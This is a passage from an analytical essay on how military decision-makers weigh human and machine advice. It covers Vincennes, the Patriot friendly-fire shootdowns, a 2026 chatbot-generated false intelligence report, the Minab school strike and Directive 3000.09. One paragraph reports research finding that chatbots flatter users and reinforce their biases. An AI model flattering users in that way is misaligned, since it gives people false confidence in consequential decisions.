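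Nobody has fully explained the reports of a descent. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, who broke in at every gap on the voice circuit so that the officers fighting the boats wouldn't forget the aircraft. By the end he was reportedly yelling. Fogarty suggested that he had called out ranges that others heard as altitudes, or had confused the two numbers on his readout. He reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which supports this idea, because a range in miles, mistaken for thousands of feet, falls by 1,000 feet for every mile the aircraft flies towards the ship.

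Navy medical specialists offered another explanation, which they called "scenario fulfillment": someone convinced that an F-14 is attacking may unconsciously distort the evidence to fit. The two explanations are compatible, since a person expecting an attack is less likely to notice that he has read the wrong number. Fogarty also found that the coordinator thought the officer above him was weak and inexperienced, and had taken over some of the leadership.

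The officer advising Rogers passed on reports of the aircraft's descent as fact. According to Crist, a glance at the readout directly in front of the officer would have shown the aircraft climbing. The officer testified that he had worked with the people making the reports, knew them to be reliable and "had no reason to doubt them".

Agreement among the crew made the reported descent more convincing than it should have been. Crowe noted that three other people supported the coordinator's belief, perhaps not independently. Suppose each of the four would report 99 percent of real descents and wrongly report 1 percent of climbs as descents. Four independent reports would then multiply the odds of a descent by about 96 million, but one report repeated by three others would multiply them by only 99.

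Memory was no better as a check. The ship's report that afternoon gave the aircraft's altitude as 7,800 feet and descending, but Aegis had recorded 12,950 feet when the missiles left the ship. One operator who remembered 7,800 feet had probably seen the altitude of the wreckage, which fell through that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the reported descent mattered. Crist thought the last report of it might have been decisive. Crowe thought that unlikely, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked. Crist's view seems stronger. Rogers had already held fire against what he believed was an F-14 that ignored warnings, so something more probably led him to fire. One pressure was the shrinking distance, since his missiles became less effective inside ten miles, and the other was the reported descent.

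### A Tornado with a missile's symbol

The Patriot crew that shot down the British jet acted on their system's classification. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Late on 22 March 2003, GMT, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. They challenged the target's transponder and got no reply. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

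Patriot's software infers what a track is from its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a transponder reply, and displays its conclusion as an icon, according to MIT Technology Review. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world and were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. The British board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

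The Patriot crew had few ways to check. Their equipment for challenging Mode 4, the encrypted transponder mode, was working, but they didn't have the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and nothing in the cockpit warned the aircrew. The board thought the missing Mode 1 codes had made the accident more likely. But if the power supply had failed completely, the codes might not have helped, because the transponder couldn't have replied in either mode.

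The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they couldn't see the wider air picture. The board thought a better view would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

Waiting would probably have prevented the shootdown too. The board concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but neglected the specific ones in Iraq and how to recognise a false alarm.

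The British summary calls the crew fully trained, while according to FlightGlobal a US Central Command report calls them newly trained. Both can be true, and a crew that has just finished a course may be especially likely to do exactly what the course taught. The Register (2004) quotes a British description of inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology but lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the aircraft.

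### The Hornet, and twelve years of ballistic missile drills

On 2 April 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The crew's decision time is less well documented than in the Tornado's case, but the classification matters because of how Patriot crews fought ballistic missiles.

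Hawley, Mares and Giammanco report in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005) that Patriots in both Gulf wars engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode, with operators monitoring. In such a mode, a person has to stop a launch rather than order one, so a wrong classification can lead to a launch unless somebody notices the mistake and acts in time.

John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist and former air-defence officer, had known Patriot since the late 1970s. He and his colleagues argue that automation turned operators into supervisors, and that the Army didn't properly understand the new job or how to train people for it. Supervisors tend to lose awareness of what is happening because they no longer handle each track themselves, and their skills decline through lack of use. An operator who trusts a wrong symbol may lack both the information and the practice to dispute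 it.

An Army briefing after the war supports this account. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied". The training was reasonable preparation for the threat Patriot faced in 1991, but it left crews out of practice when many friendly aircraft were flying.

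The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the shootdowns. It called Patriot a substantial success in missile defence. But it concluded that the system had been given too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets, as SpaceNews reports. Systems for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, and crews couldn't combine Patriot's radar picture with data from other sensors. In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the panel said the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

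### What each crew could have known about its advisers

The table compares the two better-documented cases.

| | Flight 655 | Tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Steady climb, Mode III only | Descent towards the battery, no transponder reply |
| Wrong label | F-14, entered by the crew | Anti-radiation missile, assigned by software |
| Time to decide | Under a minute at the end | About a minute |
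| Available check | Altitude on a nearby readout | Radio call through another battery |
| Effect of waiting | Wrong reports reached the captain | Software would probably have changed the label |

Rogers had good reason to trust the radar's altitude readings. The crew tested the radar's performance every week, and analysts later described its recordings as among the best they had worked with. He knew much less about how often his team mistook airliners for fighters. The ship had the Navy's highest readiness ratings, but it left for the Gulf early and missed two exercises designed for operations there. In an exercise that May, the crew had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft from other traffic. They relied mainly on Mode IV, the encrypted code that friendly military aircraft send, which can't distinguish an Iranian airliner from an Iranian fighter.

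Rogers had also certified the officer at the air-defence coordinator's console, although that officer had not completed the standard qualification for the post. In the last two minutes the officer repeatedly pressed buttons in an order the system would not accept. These errors didn't cause the misidentification, but they show that certification can be a poor guide to performance under pressure.

The crew could have estimated a base rate. The timetable listed ten airline departures from Bandar Abbas that day, while F-14s had flown one patrol a day over the previous eight days. On those figures alone, a departing aircraft was about ten times as likely to be an airliner as an F-14. But three of the last four F-14 patrols had begun at about 07:00 GMT, close to the time when Flight 655 took off. Eleven Iranian F-4 fighters had also taken off from Bandar Abbas during a battle in April. With another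 battle under way, the crew had reason to suspect that the aircraft was a fighter, but not enough to be certain.

The unanswered warnings were weaker evidence than they seemed. The crew sent five on the military distress frequency and four on the international one. The task force had told arriving ships in a briefing that neither Iranian military aircraft nor airliners would answer on the military frequency, so silence there did little to distinguish the two. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy during the climb to monitor the international frequency. The warnings also didn't make clear which aircraft the ship was calling.

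The Patriot crews had even less information. Their training hadn't covered false alarms, and they were unlikely to know how often the software mistook a jet for a missile. Yet the Defense Science Board's remark suggests people in the military already knew that the identification equipment worked poorly. This information would have been most useful to the crews, who had to decide what a missing reply meant.

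The Army Research Laboratory estimated that about 18 percent of Patriot engagements in the war were attacks on friendly aircraft. This matches the counts in Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, which reports that Patriots shot down nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar.

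The 18 percent is the share of engagements that were mistakes, whereas a false-alarm rate is the share of friendly tracks that were fired on. If Patriots had tracked friendly aircraft 10,000 times and fired at two, their false-alarm rate would have been only 0.02 percent. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even rare errors were likely to kill someone. The 18 percent also combines engagements made under two different symbols. By these counts, one of the ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles was a mistake, while the only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile hit the Tornado. A single case can't establish an error rate, but it is a reason to keep separate records for each symbol.

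### Whether the remedies conflict

The remedies proposed after the Vincennes shootdown were meant to make it easier to check people against the machine. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the transponder indicator follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe wanted senior air-defence officers to confirm important reports, especially those that changed just as the captain was about to fire. Crist said he would correct the rule that labelled every track from Iran as an assumed enemy.

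The remedies after the Patriot shootdowns were meant to provide more ways to check the machine. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to take a larger part in choosing targets. The head of RAF Strike Command wanted controllers to test every aircraft's transponder with a challenge and reply after take-off, and wanted cockpits to have a warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Army was reportedly speeding up work on Blue Force Tracking, a system for identifying friendly forces.

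Fogarty's and the British board's detailed findings are easier to reconcile than the simple lessons "trust the system" and "distrust the system," because the findings concern different kinds of machine output. The altitude on the Vincennes was a measurement, while the Patriot's missile symbol was a conclusion drawn from measurements. A crew can reasonably trust a radar's altitude reading and still ask whether a target labeled a missile could be something else that flies like one. A Patriot crew taught only to believe its system would still have fired at the Tornado, and an Aegis crew taught only to distrust its system might have ignored the altitude readout even if somebody had pointed to it.

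The conflict is harder to avoid when a real ballistic missile is approaching. Automatic engagement worked against Iraqi missiles, and Hawley and colleagues regard automation as unavoidable because modern air defence is too fast and complex for people to manage without it. Pausing over every ballistic missile symbol might save the next Hornet but let a missile hit the troops the crew was protecting. How long the crew should wait depends on the threshold for acting, which depends on what the battery is defending and how many friendly aircraft are nearby. One rule for every symbol would be too slow against ballistic missiles or too hasty against supposed anti-radiation missiles.

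Drills could cover both kinds of error. Fogarty suggested that live missile exercises include drones flying like airliners close to simulated attackers. Patriot crews could practise on a mix of real missile profiles and friendly jets that the software has mislabelled as missiles. Instructors could also add wrong voice reports to some drills and wrong symbols to others. Counting each crew's mistakes would then give commanders the error rates that neither Rogers nor the Patriot crews had.

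## How an error gains authority on its way up

On the Vincennes, a false report of a diving F-14 reached the captain by voice, from people in the same room. Written intelligence passes through more hands. An analyst writes a paragraph, someone at a higher headquarters shortens it for a daily summary, and a briefing officer puts one line of the summary on a slide. The commander who reads that line has probably never met the analyst, and can't tell whether the claim began as an observation or a guess.

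### What a summary leaves out

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and who or what has altered it since. A claim can lose its provenance even if everyone who handles it is honest. Suppose an analyst writes that a warehouse has a 40 percent chance of holding missile parts, because a covered truck stopped there in 2023. An officer with room for one line shortens this to "possible missile storage". A planner then copies the address into a list of missile storage sites, which has a column for the position but none for doubts or dates. A commander who needs 70 percent certainty to strike would have refused to do so based on the analyst's note, but might well approve a strike based on the list.

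Everyone here was doing their normal job of saving the next reader time. The NATO grades described earlier offer some protection, since a letter and a number are short enough to keep in a summary. But they help only if each person copies them and the database has a field for them.

The look of a document can also make a claim seem stronger than it is. Formal intelligence reports used to take effort to write, so the format was evidence that a claim was well founded. Suppose analysts wrote formal reports on 90 percent of their well-founded claims but only 10 percent of their weak ones, because few people would spend an hour writing up a hunch. A formal report then had a likelihood ratio of 9, and a reader who began at even odds could reasonably put the chance that the claim was well founded at 90 percent. If a language model does the formatting in a minute, analysts may write up 90 percent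 of their weak claims too. The ratio then falls to 1 and the chance stays at 50 percent, but a reader used to the old reports will probably still put it at 90.

### Two advisers and one database

A careful commander might guard against this by asking for a second opinion, but how much that helps depends on where the opinion comes from.

Suppose two advisers each answer yes-or-no questions wrongly 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on the same question only 1 percent of the time (10 percent of 10 percent). Now suppose both rely on one database that is wrong 9 percent of the time, and each also misreads it about once in 90 cases where it is right. Each adviser is still wrong 10 percent of the time, but both are wrong on the same question 9 percent of the time, because every error in the database misleads both.

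| Share of each adviser's errors that comes from the common source | Both wrong | The two agree | Agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 82% | 1.2% |
| Half | 5.3% | 91% | 5.8% |
| Nine-tenths | 9.0% | 98% | 9.2% |

When two independent advisers agree, the chance of error falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent. When two advisers who share a source agree, it barely changes, and their agreement is false corroboration. The pair with the common source will still seem better from day to day, because they disagree only 2 percent of the time, while the independent pair disagree 18 percent of the time and leave the commander to decide who is right. Adding a third and a fourth adviser who use the same database would hardly help.

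It is often hard to see that two advisers share a source. Two analysts may have read the same intercepted message, or two headquarters may each quote the other, which intelligence officers call circular reporting. Two programs can have different names and makers but use the same set of records. Advisers are independent if the mistake that misled the first could not also have misled the second. The American pairing of infrared satellites with radar meets this standard.

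A chatbot and the person who consults it may not be independent either. Defense One (2026) describes a Princeton paper which found that chatbots' tendency to flatter their users gives people false confidence and isolates them within their existing biases. An analyst who suspects a ship and asks a chatbot whether its cargo looks suspicious could get back the same suspicion, only better worded. The same article cites Wharton researchers who found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results.

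### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026).

The report began with intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which retells CNN's account, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and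 sent it out.

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says the finished report was "formatted like any other", and commanders treated it as accurate. Boarding teams were getting ready and aircraft were in the air before officials looked at the report more closely. They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage.

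The manifest and the intercepts may well have been genuine. If so, an officer who checked that they and the ship existed would have found nothing wrong and would have trusted the report more. The error was in the inference that connected them. To find it, someone had to ask who had drawn that inference, and the report's formatting made the answer harder to see.

This account rests almost entirely on people CNN did not name. Four sources said that the military moved towards intercepting the ship, and two of them described the boarding teams and the aircraft, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. One source called the report "entirely false". CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Which kind of chatbot it was may matter little, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's tools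 are mostly copies of commercial ones (Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*). The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. Their silence is weak evidence, because they might refuse to discuss a story about a secret operation whether or not it was true.

News coverage of the incident can also create false corroboration. Many outlets carried the story, but they all relied on CNN, whose four sources may themselves have learned of it from one internal briefing. Three senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter cites public reports, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released doesn't independently establish the failures. The letter may still lead to better evidence.

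Even the news coverage lost details when it was republished. The Straits Times ran a story from the news agency AFP under the title *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). AFP's text attributes the misidentification of the cargo to the chatbot. The newspaper's one-line description, written for search engines and social media, attributes it to the analyst and leaves out the chatbot.

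CNN's account is probably right in outline, because four people gave it in some detail. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before but not how many, so the account doesn't show how common such errors are. The sources also said that AI increases the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may be more willing to trust it. If so, late checks like this one probably don't catch every false report.

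### The school in Minab

The strike on the girls' school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, relied on an outdated military label. The fullest account of how that label survived is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published in September as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while the monitoring group Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 and Iranian state media reported 182.

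Evidence publicly available online showed that the school was no longer part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base less than 100 yards away. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from as early as 2017. Military Times, citing a Reuters investigation, reports that the school also had its own website.

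An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg, although the first accounts had suggested that the Defense Intelligence Agency missed them. The analyst recorded the changes in a digital tool that was not linked to MIDB, the database the military uses to develop targets. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, analysts reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated the database. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. This failure differs from that of the Chinese ship report, which lost the record of its origin, because here a correction existed but never reached the claim it corrected.

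The label then went through many reviews, by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, target planners, lawyers and commanders, according to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg. Diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before the war, so the reviewers had only days to assess more than 1,000 possible targets. According to the officials, confidence in the military label stayed high at every stage.

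Suppose a school has been mislabeled, and five reviewers each look for fresh evidence and have an even chance of catching the mistake. All five would miss it about 3 percent of the time. If they all relied on the same label instead, they would all make the same mistake, and five reviews would be little better than one. They might be worse, because the fifth reviewer can mistake the four earlier approvals for separate confirmations.

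Old pictures don't fully explain the failure. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, after the new entrances and the play area had appeared. If the figure is right, someone who studied the pictures without knowing the label might have recognised a school. The label was older than the pictures, and people who expect a military building may see one.

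Two accounts of what the software did are harder to reconcile. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff expected the Maven system to catch outdated or inconsistent intelligence by itself, which would be automation bias. But CNN reported in July that the software did give alerts. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the target-development platform included warnings that data needed checking again. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, adds that senior commanders bypassed the warnings, and that two sources gave the reason as "expediency".

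Both accounts could be true of different people. If a commander clears a warning, a lawyer or planner who sees the target later may assume that the software found no problem. It is easy to see why someone in a hurry would clear the warnings. Suppose 600 of 1,000 entries carried a warning, and ten entries were wrong, all of them among the 600. A warning would then raise the chance that an entry was wrong from 1 percent to only 1.7 percent, and an officer who dismissed every warning would be right 98 percent of the time. But if hitting a school is a thousand times as bad as spending ten minutes on a check, a 0.1 percent chance of hitting one is enough to justify the check.

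The table sets out how well supported each part of the story is.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| A precision strike hit a working school | Satellite images and verified videos |
| The school had been separate from the base for about ten years | Satellite images, some of them open to anyone |
| The missiles were American | Videos, missile fragments and unnamed officials; the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility |
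| An analyst noticed the change in 2019 | Unnamed officials |
| Some staff expected Maven to catch old data | Unnamed officials |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about the data's age | Three unnamed sources |

The Pentagon's findings would settle much of this, but it has been slow to release them. Cohen reports that an independent officer submitted a version of the findings to Central Command in April. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace this stage. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

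### Whether people or software were at fault

Most officials who spoke in the first weeks blamed people. Those who talked to The New York Times (2026) thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike, and that a common human error in wartime was more likely. Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign were blunter with Albergotti (2026), whose Semafor article was headlined *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. They pointed to stale data that people had entered and maintained, and that Maven had only received. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism.

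Palantir similarly says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Bloomberg reports that Palantir has since added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for facts that would rule it out. This suggests that the check was technically feasible, though it doesn't prove that the company should have added it earlier.

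The officials are right about where the error came from, since the wrong label existed long before Maven, but their case is weaker on why it survived. They spoke in March, months before the 2019 note and the bypassed warnings became public. According to later reporting, the Pentagon's own investigators thought staff had relied too heavily on AI. Palantir's reply also suggests that nobody may have been checking the data's age, if the staff thought the software was doing it and the company thought the staff were.

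Speed matters too, even if the software adds no errors of its own. Suppose one entry in 500 is wrong. A staff that strikes 100 targets a day would hit a wrong one about every five days, while a staff that strikes 1,000 would hit two a day. With the same database, the faster staff would have a tenth of the time to check each entry. Maven's scores for recognising objects in pictures have little bearing on this, because the label came from a database.

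Some claims about AI's role have also grown as they were repeated. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, wrote that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, which helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. The Decoder wrote that the language model Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets. The Decoder's claim may have merged the number of coordinates generated with the number of targets hit, and someone who read only that version would blame the wrong program.

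### What the checks would have cost

In both cases, staff can label where a claim came from, record how old the underlying observation is, and look for a second source independent of the first.

In the ship case, the analyst could have added an origin label in a few seconds, with one line stating that a chatbot had inferred the cargo from a manifest and intercepts and that nobody had checked the inference. The label wouldn't have shown that the inference was wrong, but it would have prompted the check earlier, before any aircraft took off. On the NATO scale, a chatbot with no track record would have been graded F, and few commanders would order an armed boarding of a Chinese ship on an F-graded source without asking for more information.

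The next step would have been to have a cargo or weapons specialist read the manifest. That might take two hours, during which a ship making 15 knots would cover 30 nautical miles and a patrol aircraft could keep it in view. This check would catch a bad inference but miss a forged document, because the specialist would be reading the same manifest. An independent source, such as photographs of the ship being loaded or an informant at the port, could take a day or more to find. That delay would be acceptable if the ship had days left to sail, but much less so if it were about to enter a port where nobody could board it. CNN didn't report the ship's destination.

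Knowing the data's age would probably have helped little in the ship's case, since the intelligence seems to have been recent. At Minab, the data's age was the most obvious clue, and software can compare dates for 1,000 targets almost instantly. But the date must be when the target was last observed. Several reviews had left the old label in place, and if each review reset the date, a decade-old fact would look recent.

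Acting on the warnings takes the most time. If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a building with recent pictures, checking 1,000 targets would take 167 hours of work. A cell of 20 people, the size the 18th Airborne Corps used in its exercises, could finish in a little over eight hours, or in five if it checked only the 600 entries with warnings in the earlier example. Planners had days, so they could probably have done this, but not easily, since the same people were also choosing weapons and writing orders.

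The second source was unusually easy to find at Minab, because the school was on public maps and had a website. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing every target with services such as Google Maps. If this flagged 50 targets in 1,000, one analyst could check them all in about eight hours, or the cell of 20 could do it in 25 minutes. The comparison would miss a school that isn't online, and an enemy who knew about the check could put a false school on the map. Still, a public map would have given the reviewers at Minab a source that doesn't inherit mistakes from a military database, which they lacked.

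Rewording a question can also make a second opinion more independent. Asking an imagery specialist "is this still the naval facility?" suggests an answer. If the question is "what is this?", the specialist has to work from the walls, the entrances and the sports markings, and answering takes no longer. Central Command's civilian-harm team might have examined the building this way, because its job is to find out who is in a place rather than to confirm a target. According to officials cited by Bloomberg, cuts had reduced the team from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site.

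If the checks hadn't finished in time, commanders could have struck the rest of the base and either left out the one building with the old record or put that building off to the second day. Waiting has drawbacks even with a fixed target, because people and equipment may leave once the bombing starts, but the building would still have been there.

If a missile launcher will drive away in ten minutes, there is no time for most of these checks. The commander can read an origin label and a date in seconds, but only if somebody attached them when the information was new. A second source is available in time only if, say, a drone and a radio intercept already cover the same place. For such targets, staff have to do the checks in advance, including on many sites that nobody will ever strike.

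## Who may overrule whom: rules that set the weight of human and machine advice

A commander with ten minutes before a missile launcher drives away can't decide from scratch how much weight to give each adviser. Armed forces therefore decide much of this beforehand, with rules on who may fire, who may stop an attack, and what happens if nobody answers in time.

### Approving, objecting and informing

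Under an approval rule, software proposes a target and nothing happens until a person agrees. Pentagon policy puts Maven under this rule, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had to order the launch. Under a veto rule, the machine acts unless a person stops it, which is how Patriots engaged ballistic missiles. Under an information rule, the machine only reports what it detects, and a person decides what to do. On the Vincennes, the crew classified the aircraft and decided to fire, using altitudes and transponder codes from Aegis.

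Armed forces apply the same rules to people. A tactical action officer who must ask the captain before firing works under an approval rule. The U.S. Navy also uses "command by negation", in which a subordinate commander acts on his own judgement and keeps his senior informed, and the senior intervenes only to stop him.

Approval and veto rules differ most in the cases nobody has time to examine. Suppose software labels 100 tracks hostile during a raid, and 90 of them are hostile. The operator has time to examine 40, picked at random, and judges all 40 correctly.

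| Rule | Hostile tracks engaged | Hostile tracks let through | Friendly tracks fired on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 36 | 54 | 0 |
| Veto | 90 | 0 | 6 |

The operator is equally skilled and busy in both rows. The operator's lack of time harms the troops behind the battery under the approval rule and friendly aircrews under the veto rule. The earlier threshold formula shows which rule is better. An unexamined track is 90 percent likely to be hostile, so firing by default makes sense if hitting a friendly aircraft is less than nine times as bad as letting a hostile one through. A base under missile attack might meet that condition. A staff choosing buildings to bomb rarely would, because most buildings can still be struck the next day.

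The rules also differ in who answers for a mistake. Under an approval rule, the record shows who approved the action. Under a veto rule, the operator may be at fault only for failing to press a button within a few seconds, and the officer who switched on the automatic mode has at least as much to explain. Under an information rule, the person who made the decision answers for it, though a false reading may excuse it.

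Some rules give an adviser more power to stop an attack than to start one. When American aircraft attack close to friendly troops, anybody on the radio net may call "abort", but only a qualified controller can clear the attack. Suppose three people check each strike independently, and each catches half of the bad strikes and wrongly stops 5 percent of the good ones. If any one of them can stop a strike, 12.5 percent of the bad strikes and 86 percent of the good ones go ahead. If all three must object to stop a strike, 87.5 percent of the bad ones go ahead.

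Software can be given the power to overrule a person. Some F-16 fighters carry a program that takes control and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, for instance because the pilot has passed out in a hard turn. Few people object, because failing to pull up can kill the pilot, while an unnecessary pull-up usually wastes only a moment. The data warnings at Minab could have worked similarly, holding back a target until someone had rechecked it, but commanders could reportedly bypass them.

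### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023.

The directive classifies weapons by whether a person selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank doesn't, so a missile sent to find and hit any tank of a certain model is an autonomous weapon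 even though a person launched it.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". It doesn't require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the revision didn't add it. An officer who decides where and when to switch on an automatic mode may already be exercising enough judgement to comply.

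Most autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before development, and again before they enter service. The deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack, provided they target equipment rather than people. The weapons that leave an operator the least time to object can therefore avoid the most senior review. This is reasonable, because nobody can approve shots at 50 incoming missiles one by one, and the exempt weapons must still pass realistic tests. But defensive systems can also kill by mistake, as one did when it mistook the Hornet for an incoming missile and killed its pilot.

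The directive doesn't specify an error rate. It requires the department to cut unintended engagements "to acceptable levels", which it says doesn't mean minimizing risk by never firing, and it gives an under secretary the job of overseeing work on minimum thresholds for reliability. Its definition of failure covers human error, confusing displays and enemy decoys as well as faulty software. In effect, the crew and the machine have to meet one standard together. This is sensible, but without a number it is hard to show that they have failed to meet it.

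The directive's largest gap for a commander taking advice is that it doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons. A chatbot like the one behind the Chinese ship report falls outside it. Maven is harder to place, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that cue targets to an operator or prioritize selected targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, argues for tighter definitions without an overhaul, because people routinely confuse the existing categories. CSIS's wider definition would burden the staffs that use such software, but it would bring the program that proposes a target under the same testing rules as the missile.

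### The changes of 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 in a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself. The memorandum created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the board's power extends to testing and that the department must adopt the newest models within 30 days of their release. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute, so the board could apparently waive some of the testing the directive requires.

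Kane and Chaudhry support removing many of the old barriers, but they object that the Pentagon raised the number of companies approved to supply leading models to its most secret networks from one to eight without adding the people and facilities to evaluate them. They expect operators to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and to work around it. Operators seem at least as likely to trust it too much, since a staff that has used one model for months may carry its trust over to the next. Thirty days is long enough to run thousands of test questions through a model, but much too short to learn how often tired officers catch its mistakes.

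In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets, without publishing it. Bloomberg saw the text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries its report. The doctrine says that people initiate actions in current practice, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would be a move from approval rules to veto rules. It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, but that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The two statements are compatible because the doctrine's new chapter is about the future and the official was describing the present.

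President Trump then signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) on 5 June. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), it ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. Contracts must also prevent companies from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, so the company that knows most about a model's faults cannot veto its use. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how the department would limit the risks if the new directive shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

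The 90 days ended on 3 September. Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, a later article on arms talks at the United Nations, still described the January 2023 text as the American rule.

### Promises between governments

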